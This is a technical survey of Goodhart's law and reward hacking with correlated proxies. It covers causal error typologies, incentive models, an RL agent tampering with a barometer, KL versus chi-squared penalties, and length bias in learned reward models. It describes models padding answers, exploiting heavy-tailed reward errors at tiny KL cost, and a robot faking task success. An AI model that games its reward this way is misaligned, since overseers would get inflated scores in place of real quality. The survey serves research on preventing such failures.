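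In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz extends this approach by classifying mistakes about such diagrams. A *structural* error is about which variables matter and which cause which. For example, researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques contribute to Alzheimer's disease and developed drugs to remove them, but the plaques may be only a symptom. Someone makes a *functional* error when they know which variables affect which but mistake the shape of the relationship, as when a designer assumes that each extra paragraph helps as much as the last. A *randomness* error is about how likely different outcomes are. For example, someone who underestimates how common very severe accidents are will prepare badly for them, even if they correctly understand what causes accidents.

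The typology also distinguishes mistakes by when they arose. The designer may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed between the observation and the intervention, or the intervention itself may have broken a relationship that would otherwise have held. Mateusz notes that, strictly, an intervention cannot break a correct causal diagram. If it seems to, the diagram left out a route by which the intervention had an effect. This suggests that a designer whose correlation disappears during optimisation should look for an arrow missing from the diagram, such as one from the reward to padding.

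The two classifications don't match exactly. Mateusz translates regressional failure as an intervention that affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. Padding fits that description, but Manheim and Garrabrant would call it manipulation of the metric, and regressional failure as they define it needs no intervention. The typology's categories can also be hard to separate. One of its examples of a functional error is the belief that a little alcohol improves health. The apparent benefit came partly from counting former heavy drinkers as non-drinkers, which looks more like a structural error.

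Mateusz also claims that all such problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failure can happen without any misunderstanding. For example, someone who builds many windmills in one place may know that they will slow the wind. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the statistical relationship as a failure, while Mateusz counts only cases where the result disappoints and better knowledge would have led to a different action. If the builder allowed for the slower wind, the old relationship still collapsed, so the case is a failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition but not by Mateusz's.

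### Effort and padding

A small model shows how an optimiser divides its work when it can raise the proxy in two ways. Effort z, such as checking facts and reporting what it finds, raises accuracy and length equally. Padding p raises only length. Measured from a starting point of zero,

x = z and y = z + p.

Let the costs be ½ · 4z² for effort and ½ · p² for padding, so effort has a cost coefficient of 4 and padding has one of 1. If each unit of length earns a reward of 1, the optimiser maximises

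z + p − ½ · 4z² − ½ · p².

The optimizer increases each activity until the penalty for one more small unit would equal the reward. For effort this gives 4z = 1, so z = 0.25. For padding it gives p = 1. Length, the proxy, rises by 1.25 and accuracy by only 0.25, so a fifth of the gain in the proxy reflects greater accuracy.

Suppose the designer observed the model before padding was available, when effort varied from question to question. Length and accuracy were equal in every answer, so their correlation was exactly 1. The real share of the gain is c_p / (c_z + c_p), where c_z and c_p are the cost coefficients of effort and padding. This share depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients, so the correlation does not affect it.

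A smaller reward doesn't improve the mix. With a reward of b per unit of length, the optimiser chooses z = b/4 and p = b, so the real share, z/(z + p), is still a fifth.

The correlation can persist even when most of the extra length is padding. Suppose the cost coefficient for effort is 2 on easy questions and 8 on hard ones, and the one for padding is unchanged. At a reward of 1, easy questions get 0.5 units of effort and hard ones get 0.125, and both get one unit of padding. Their lengths are 1.5 and 1.125, so the longer answers are still more accurate. The correlation is still 1, so a designer who recalculated it after training would see no problem.

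Accuracy rises in this model because padding doesn't raise the cost of effort. Adding ½zp to the cost function makes each activity's marginal cost rise as the other increases. The optimiser then chooses about 0.13 units of effort and 0.93 of padding, and the real share falls to an eighth. If the added term is zp, effort falls to zero. This interaction is a milder form of the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

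### Correlated levels and aligned actions

Economists developed models of this kind to study pay. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes an employee, the agent, who chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂. The actions contribute to what the employer values (x) and to what the employer can measure and reward (y):

x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε and y = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ.

The terms ε and φ cover events outside the agent's control. The actions cost the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂², and the employer pays a bonus of b for each unit of y. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best choice is a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, so the agent divides the work according to its effect on the measure. The bonus that maximises the value produced minus the cost of the actions is

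b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. If they point the same way, the measure rewards actions in proportion to their true value. If they are at right angles, the best bonus is zero.

The formula doesn't contain the correlation between x and y, which depends partly on ε and φ. Gibbons credits this point to the economist George Baker and gives the example of a division's earnings and the firm's stock price. The two may correlate strongly because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid by earnings has a reason to neglect the long run. Rasmusen (2007), in notes on the published version of Gibbons's survey, singled out Baker's point as the one he found novel.

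In the most extreme case, the true objective is x = a₁ + ε and the measure is y = a₂ + φ. If ε and φ are almost identical, the correlation can be close to 1, but raising the measure through a₂ adds nothing to the true objective. Answer length could resemble this if good sources made answers longer and more accurate, but the optimiser could affect length only by padding. The reverse is also possible. If x = a₁ and y = a₁ + φ, and φ varies enormously, the correlation is close to zero, but a bonus on y still leads a risk-neutral agent to do exactly the right work.

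Noise can do harm because an agent who dislikes risk needs compensation for an unpredictable bonus. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) follows Baker in using the angle θ to measure distortion.

Setting a₁ = 2z and a₂ = p puts the costs of effort and padding in Gibbons's form, so that f = (0.5, 0) and g = (0.5, 1). The angle θ between f and g is about 63 degrees, and the best bonus is 0.2. At that bonus, the accuracy gained minus the cost of the work is 0.025. This is a fifth, or cos² θ, of the 0.125 the designer could get by rewarding accuracy directly. At a bonus of 1, the net gain is −0.375 because the optimiser pads so much. These figures assume that accuracy and cost are in the same unit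 and that the designer bears the cost.

The angle is meaningful only after this adjustment. In the original units, effort and padding have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and cos² θ would wrongly suggest that half the value was attainable. Schnedler (2003) shows a related problem with existing measures of misallocated effort. They all imply that an unbiased signal of the benefit is best, but this is true only under restrictive assumptions, such as equal marginal costs for different tasks.

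Kaarbøe and Olsen report Baker's explanation of why a school might give standardised tests but not use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores may be informative as long as nobody has a reason to raise them. If pay depended on them, teachers would "teach to the test", and scores would rise without education improving to match. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that removing the bonus may not remove the incentive, because good scores can make a teacher look talented and lead to a higher salary later. Similarly, a designer who records length without rewarding it still selects for length if they later use the records to decide which version of a model to keep.

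### A learner that tampers with a barometer

An optimiser that learns by trial and error can observe the results of its own interventions, so it might discover which correlations are useless. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tested this with a simulated dog whose goal is a walk in Scotland.

The dog can see a barometer, which shows the air pressure correctly 90% of the time. High pressure leads to sunshine in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure leads to rain equally often. The dog can wait, go out with a coat, go out without one, or press a button that sets the next barometer reading to high. Going out without a coat earns 8 in sunshine and −8 in rain. Going out with a coat earns 4 in rain and −8 in sunshine. Waiting or pressing the button earns −1.

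In the first experiment, the pressure in each period was independent of the pressure in the period before. After a genuine high reading, the probability of sunshine, P(sunshine | high reading), is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After the dog presses the button, the reading is high whatever the pressure, so the probability of sunshine, P(sunshine | do(high reading)), is 50% and the same walk earns 0 on average.

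Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another. A2C is *on-policy* and learns only about the policy it is currently following. When the pressure itself was hidden, DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button after a low reading and then go out without a coat, with a mean reward of 2.05. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a genuine high reading, with a mean reward of 4.15. When the dog could see the pressure, neither algorithm relied on the button.

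In a second experiment, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. With the pressure hidden, DQN again pressed the button in every run, following the original strategy in eight runs and a variant in two. A2C found what Ashton considers the best strategy in every run, and its mean reward was 3.58, compared with 0.87 for DQN.

Ashton's explanation is that DQN learns from random batches of stored experiences. Its input in each period did not include the previous action, so genuine high readings and those produced by the button looked the same. Good results after genuine readings therefore made all high readings seem valuable. A2C learned only from experiences under its current policy, which made the effects of pressing the button easier to detect.

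This is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. DQN and A2C differ in more ways than being off-policy and on-policy, and Ashton trained DQN on 100,000 episodes and A2C on 20,000. He says that including earlier states and actions in the input might solve the problem, and that A2C's success could be an artefact of this environment.

A2C's reward depended on the weather, so it could learn from getting wet that pressing the button was useless. An optimiser of a correlated proxy lacks this advantage. If the reward had been the barometer reading itself, pressing the button would have been the correct strategy for either algorithm. Likewise, an optimiser rewarded for length cannot learn from its own experience that padding fails to improve accuracy.

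### Is causal knowledge enough?

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their features in response to a decision rule, as when loan applicants try to raise their credit scores. They distinguish *gaming*, which changes the features but not the outcome the decision-maker cares about, from *improvement*, which changes both. They prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

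If a method could always identify which features to reward to improve accuracy, its output would provide information about which features cause accuracy. The method would therefore need causal information, which correlations alone generally can't supply. That information could come from an experiment, from knowledge of how the model works, or from assumptions, as in causal reward models. The designer doesn't need to know the whole causal diagram.

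In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns from causally structured data without taking that structure into account ends up with a proxy that is misaligned with the true goal. Their formalism covers the familiar case of a confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

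However, knowing that length causes accuracy doesn't make length a safe thing to maximise. In arbitrary units, suppose that

x = y − y²/4,

and that length is the only cause of accuracy. An experiment that raises y from 0 to 1 raises x from 0 to 0.75. The designer may conclude, correctly, that longer answers are more accurate because they are longer. But accuracy peaks at y = 2, returns to zero at y = 4 and falls to −1.25 at y = 5, where a straight line through the experimental results would predict 3.75. Randomisation removes confounding within the range that the experiment covers, and provides no evidence about lengths outside it.

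Mateusz's claim that causal knowledge is enough in principle is compatible with this, because the claim is about knowing all the relevant facts, including the shape of every relationship and the distribution of every random influence. Someone who knew all that could calculate the best length and stop there, but could also predict how accurate each kind of answer would be, and so would have little reason to reward length at all.

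## Training a policy close to a reference policy

A correlation observed among a model's ordinary answers still holds approximately if training changes the probabilities of those answers only slightly. Developers therefore often train a policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. They don't need to know what causes accuracy, but they do need a suitable measure of departure and a limit on its size.

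### A guaranteed gain

Let accuracy x and length y be standardised under the reference policy, with correlation r. We can split accuracy into a part that length predicts and a remainder:

x = ry + √(1 − r²) · e.

Under the reference policy, e has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with y. This is true of any two features with correlation r, whatever their distributions.

For each answer, let L be its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence* C is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. The trained policy's average of any feature equals the reference policy's average of the product of L and that feature. The proxy gain d is the trained policy's average length, so it equals the reference policy's average of yL.

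Now split the change in probabilities in the same way:

L − 1 = dy + w.

The term dy is the smallest change that produces a proxy gain of d. The term w covers every other change, is uncorrelated with y, and has variance C − d².

Since e is uncorrelated with y, only w can change the average of e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares, so the average of e can fall by at most √(C − d²). The gain in accuracy is therefore at least

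rd − √((1 − r²)(C − d²)).

At r = 0.6 and d = 1, this is 0.6 − 0.8√(C − 1), which is positive only if C is below 1.56. C must be at least 1, because a proxy gain of d requires a divergence of at least d².

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a slightly different guarantee. In the same notation, it states that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · (d − √((1 − r²)C)),

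provided that the trained policy never does anything the reference policy never does. Their proof splits the proxy into a multiple of the true reward plus a remainder, and then applies Cauchy–Schwarz. The two guarantees become positive at the same point, when C is below d²/(1 − r²), but the first is never weaker. It is the best possible guarantee for someone who knows only r, d and C, because some true reward with correlation r makes the loss exactly that large.

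Laidlaw and colleagues show that the gain they guarantee can't exceed √C · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. Despite the factor 1/r, this maximum rises with the correlation, from a third of √C at r = 0.6 to 0.63 of √C at r = 0.9.

The four-cell table of long and short answers shows how loose the guarantees are. Suppose training makes every answer long, so d = 1, but also changes the share of long answers that are accurate, which is 80% under the reference policy.

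| Long answers that are accurate | C | Theorem 5.1 | First guarantee | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.125 | −0.28 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0% | 9 | −2.33 | −1.66 | −1 |

The guarantees are also pessimistic for simple selection. If length is normally distributed and the designer keeps the longer half of the answers, then d = 0.80 and C = 1. At r = 0.6, a gain is guaranteed only if C is below 0.995, so the bound just fails to guarantee any improvement. If length and accuracy are jointly normal, the actual gain is 0.48. The bound is lower because it must hold for every possible relationship between the two features, including ones in which the longer half contains some disastrous answers.

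### Choosing the penalty

Theorem 5.1 suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ√C, where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The reference policy has zero gain and zero penalty, so the best policy by this objective has a guaranteed improvement of at least zero. Its true reward is therefore no lower than the reference policy's, provided that r is correct and training finds the optimum.

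In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, maximising length produced only the very long, badly wrong answers. Penalties change this result as follows.

| Objective | Short | Sound | Very long | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| Length alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |
| Length with a KL penalty | 37% | 62% | 1.0% | 0.57 |
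| Length with the chi-squared penalty | 0% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.90 |

The KL row uses the coefficient that gives the highest accuracy, which a designer wouldn't know. The chi-squared row uses the λ from the theorem.

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its length. If an extra unit of length doubles an answer's relative probability, five extra units multiply it by 32. A penalty strong enough to keep very long answers rare also leaves many short answers in place. With a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier rises linearly with length, so the policy can eliminate short answers without producing many very long ones.

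Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the difference to how each penalty treats an answer that has become much more common. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one. An answer that is now 100 times as likely counts as 4.6 in the first average and 99 in the second.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

If the proxy is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise it enormously with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. This other distribution produces extreme values very rarely, but much more often than the reference does.

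Suppose the probability of a proxy value above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, so a value above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such a value once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises the average proxy value by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003 nats. Accuracy hardly changes, since 99,999 in 100,000 answers still come from the reference distribution.

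The same policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. A proxy with finite variance can't rise by more than √C standard deviations, so limiting C also limits the proxy gain. If the proxy's variance is infinite, the correlation r is undefined and neither guarantee applies.

The theorem also applies to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. Kwa and colleagues combine it with a second result, that a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. Therefore, if the true reward is light-tailed and error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy can grow without limit while the true reward ends up no better than the base model's. Unlike their theorems about selection, this result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

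The expected true reward under the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, the proxy has a continuous distribution, and the true reward has no upper limit. When length and accuracy are jointly normal, a penalty coefficient of β per nat leads the best policy to shift the whole distribution of standardised length up by 1/β. At r = 0.6 and β = 0.5, average length rises by 2 and average accuracy by 1.2, at a divergence of 2 nats. Halving β doubles both gains.

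The negative theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that this depends on the training dynamics. With a fixed coefficient on the KL penalty, they think it is more likely that the proxy and the divergence both grow, which could allow the true reward to grow as well. They are more concerned about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some developers do. They argue informally that a policy can vary three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. To score higher at the same KL divergence, it can make the exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by reducing either their frequency or the quality of the other answers. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, reducing that quality affects the score less. A bounded or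 light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (networks trained to score responses as people would), Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The scores of the chat model's texts were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller reward model's scores of random sequences. Starling's scores of random sequences included one extreme value, which could indicate a heavy tail. The result for the chat model's texts matters more, because developers start training from a model that writes sensible text.

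Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the study also included a search for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.026. Selecting high-scoring answers would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

These measurements suggest that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error would usually make the whole score heavy-tailed. The positive theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality, which the measurements don't test and which Kwa and colleagues doubt. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

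### Small changes that accumulate

Theorem 5.1 compares occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that each policy spends in each state-action pair. Developers more often penalise the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. This difference is easier to calculate.

The two methods are equivalent when a language model writes one response to each prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL versions are also equivalent when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The methods differ when an agent acts repeatedly in an environment where small changes in its actions can accumulate.

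The proof uses an environment with four states, which we can match to the four combinations of length and accuracy in the running example. Suppose an agent spends 40% of its discounted time writing long, accurate text, 40% writing short, inaccurate text, and 10% in each of the other two states, so that length and accuracy correlate at 0.6. At each step in the short, accurate state, the agent has a 1% chance of switching to the long, inaccurate state. No other switches are possible, and the discount factor is 0.99.

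Training on length doubles the chance of switching, from 1% to 2%. The share of time spent on short, accurate text falls from 10% to 6.7%, and the share spent on long, inaccurate text rises from 10% to 13.3%. Length rises by 0.066 standard deviations, and accuracy falls by the same amount.

The KL divergence between a 1% chance and a 2% chance is 0.004 nats, and the agent faces this choice 6.7% of the time, so the average divergence is 0.00026. A KL penalty on actions would need a coefficient above 250 to outweigh the gain of 0.066 from the change. If the discount factor were closer to 1 and the switch correspondingly rarer, the KL penalty would shrink towards zero but the loss of accuracy would stay about the same. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.022, which gives a penalty of 0.119 at r = 0.6. This is larger than the gain, so the occupancy penalty prevents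 the change.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can fail to prevent this problem however the designer scales them. For each such penalty and each correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

Occupancy measures are harder to work with because they can't be calculated directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a state-action pair came from. An optimal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the pair's probabilities under the two policies. The training algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on this ratio from the reward at each step. To keep training stable, it clips very large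 penalties and discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end when it estimates the divergence. Because of these adjustments, ORPO only approximates the objective that has the guarantee, and they matter most for behaviour that was very rare under the reference policy.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, each with its own reference policy.

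- **Traffic.** This is the simulator described earlier, with average speed as the proxy. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic.** A policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions, and the reference policy imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones.
- **Glucose.** A policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures risks to the patient's health, and the proxy favours spending less on insulin. The reference policy imitates an existing insulin controller.
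- **Language model.** Pythia 1.4B learns from a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as the true reward.
- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The reference policy learned from the true reward but acts at random 10% of the time.

The pandemic proxy is a subset proxy, whereas average speed and insulin cost are closer to correlated proxies in the narrow sense.

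In all five environments, the proxy and the true reward correlated positively under the reference policy. Training on the proxy without a penalty broke the correlation and reduced the true reward to well below the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
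|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |
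| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy helped most in the glucose experiment. Penalties on actions prevented the collapse but left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step changes its actions only a little, but it can still let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty increases with this drift, and using it closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

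The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. The occupancy rows count states and actions together. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted states alone in the pandemic environment, KL did better than chi-squared, at −10.24 against −10.68. In traffic, chi-squared on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

For the language model, they also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. The models trained with chi-squared won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run. Those trained with KL won a median of 51.5%, but one run won only 12%. The larger reward model, which serves as the "true" reward in this environment, is also a proxy. They didn't train a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

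Choosing the best coefficient required measuring the true reward, which a designer relying on a proxy usually can't do at scale. The true reward can be very sensitive to this choice. In the traffic environment, dividing the best coefficient for the chi-squared occupancy penalty by four reduced the median true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, which is almost as bad as using no penalty.

The best coefficients were also smaller than the theorem's formula, λ = σ√(1 − r²), gives for a moderate correlation. In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the best coefficient for state-action occupancy was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation r of 0.98. With a weaker correlation, this coefficient would be smaller than the formula gives, and the policies' good results would depend on the true reward not being the worst one consistent with r.

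### Training against the worst true reward

ORPO uses one formula for the penalty and doesn't identify which true reward would give a particular policy the lowest return. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build this worst case into the training objective. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set.

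An adversary who knows the policy would choose a true reward that is low wherever the policy has increased probabilities more than the proxy gain required. In the notation above, this is the true reward whose remainder e is proportional to −w. The policy's return is then exactly rd − √((1 − r²)(C − d²)), so Liu and colleagues' objective is the guarantee derived at the start of this section.

This objective doesn't penalise the part of the change in probabilities that is needed for the proxy gain. In the example with three kinds of answer, its best policy makes each answer's relative probability proportional to the answer's length. The share of short answers falls to zero and the share of very long ones rises to 1.0%, compared with 1.7% under Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Average accuracy is 0.94 instead of 0.90.

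A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This excludes many rewards that nobody would want, so the policy can be less cautious. It also lets the designer see which weights would do the most damage. But the designer must list the relevant features, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge would be hard for glucose control without medical knowledge.

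They tested their methods in the same five environments. They report that their policies had higher worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of test, because their method maximises the worst-case return. In a more independent test, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. The general version had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The average returns moved closer together as the correlation fell.

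The version that assumes known features performed best when the true reward used those features. Its performance declined when the true reward contained features missing from training, while the general version performed about the same. The designer's list of features therefore helps only if it is reasonably complete.

Part of the improvement over ORPO came from training the discriminator for longer. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same extra discriminator training, its worst-case performance improved and it spent less time in states that the reference policy never visited. An undertrained discriminator underestimates how unusual such states are. Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that accurate estimates need many samples. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part of the error can take 16 times as many samples.

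Their worst-case figures also leave out any trajectory that reaches a state-action pair the reference policy never visits, because the worst case there would be unboundedly bad. They report the time spent in such pairs separately.

### Stopping early

A designer can also stay near the reference policy by stopping training early. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping method relies on the geometry of occupancy measures.

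If each policy is again a point, with its occupancies as coordinates, the points fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces. The proxy increases fastest in one fixed direction, and the true reward in another. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But when a policy reaches a face of the polytope that blocks this direction, it has to move along the face to keep increasing the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

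Suppose a model can give a short, medium or long answer, with lengths of 0, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 0, 3 and 2. Its starting policy gives each answer equally often. The polytope is a triangle, and the angle between the two directions is 38 degrees. The cosine of this angle, 0.79, is the correlation between length and accuracy under the starting policy.

Changing the policy in the direction that increases the proxy fastest eliminates short answers and leaves 40% medium and 60% long. Average accuracy rises from 1.67 to 2.4. The model can then increase average length only by replacing medium answers with long ones, so accuracy falls to 2. Average length, the proxy, rises throughout.

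A designer who knows the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but not the true reward itself, can still tell when to stop training. If that angle is at most θ degrees, a step within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction can't reduce the true reward. Here the limit is 52 degrees. The first stage of training moves in the proxy's direction, and the second moves along the edge of the triangle, 71 degrees away from it. The designer therefore stops after the first stage and keeps the accuracy of 2.4.

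This rule can skip a second stage that would have been beneficial. Some true rewards at the same 38-degree angle strongly favour long answers over medium ones. For the one on the opposite side of the proxy's direction, stopping at the edge gives up 58% of the gain that further training would have produced. The guarantee also assumes that training moves steadily in the steepest direction, which may not be true for a large neural network.

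### What the designer has to know

All the guarantees require knowing the correlation r or the angle. To estimate r, someone has to check the accuracy of some of the reference policy's answers. If 100 checked answers give an estimate of 0.6, a standard approximation for normally distributed features gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.73. The limit on C for a proxy gain of 1 could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1.

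Rare answers can make the estimate far worse than this range suggests. In the example with three kinds of answer, a designer who checks 100 answers will probably estimate a correlation of exactly 1. The formula λ = σ√(1 − r²) then gives a penalty of zero, and the model learns to produce only very long, badly wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to select the best r. They tuned r in each environment by trying several values and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the gridworld and the language model, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. In traffic, the best ORPO coefficient corresponded to a correlation of 0.98, so the best settings for the two methods implied very different reliability for the same proxy.

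Even with the correct r, a weak reference policy limits what training can achieve. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no policy can raise the true reward by more than √C standard deviations, and the guaranteed gain can't exceed r√C. At r = 0.6, a guaranteed gain of 2 standard deviations requires C to be at least 11, which is about as large a change as restricting the model to a random twelfth of its ordinary behaviour. If the reference model never checks a source, the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that does, even if that policy's answers would be much more accurate.

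The pandemic results may reflect this limit. The best penalised policy closed only 21% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 84% in traffic. The difference could also arise because the pandemic proxy omits political costs.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both proxy and true reward, but no policy has a positive guarantee under Theorem 5.1. For every such r, there is also an environment in which maximising the guarantee leads to the best possible policy. A designer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone how much a cautious training method will gain.

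## Correlated features in learned rewards

In the running example, the designer decides to reward length. Language model developers more often use a reward model trained on people's judgements, and this model can learn to reward length even though nobody chose length as a proxy.

### Why comparisons lead to a reward for length

The training data usually consist of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the person picks an answer with reward R₁ over one with reward R₂ with probability

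exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible.

Suppose the preferred answer is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. If the learned reward is ax + by, where x is accuracy and y is length, the difference in reward is a + b in every comparison. A reward for accuracy alone (a = 1, b = 0) then fits the data exactly as well as a reward for length alone (a = 0, b = 1). More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this ambiguity in learned rewards doesn't depend on sample size.

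Length can also get a positive weight when the data do separate the two features, because a network can measure length more reliably than it can judge facts. Let accuracy x and length y be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, and let m = x + n be the network's estimate of accuracy, where n is an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Even if people care only about accuracy, the best available prediction of it is

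0.39m + 0.37y.

This is correct for ordinary answers, because if two answers have the same estimate m, the longer one is more accurate on average. But padding an answer by two standard deviations raises its reward by 0.73 without making it more accurate. The training loss depends only on answers in the dataset, so it doesn't penalise this error unless the dataset contains padded answers. A network that estimated accuracy better would put less weight on length. If n had a variance of 0.1, the weight would be 0.08.

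### How much of the improvement was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this happens in practice. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements from WebGPT, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogues from RLCD, a dataset whose preferences come from prompting a model for better and worse replies. For each set, they trained a reward model, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

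| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from moving to bins of longer answers. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains part of the higher figure for that dataset.

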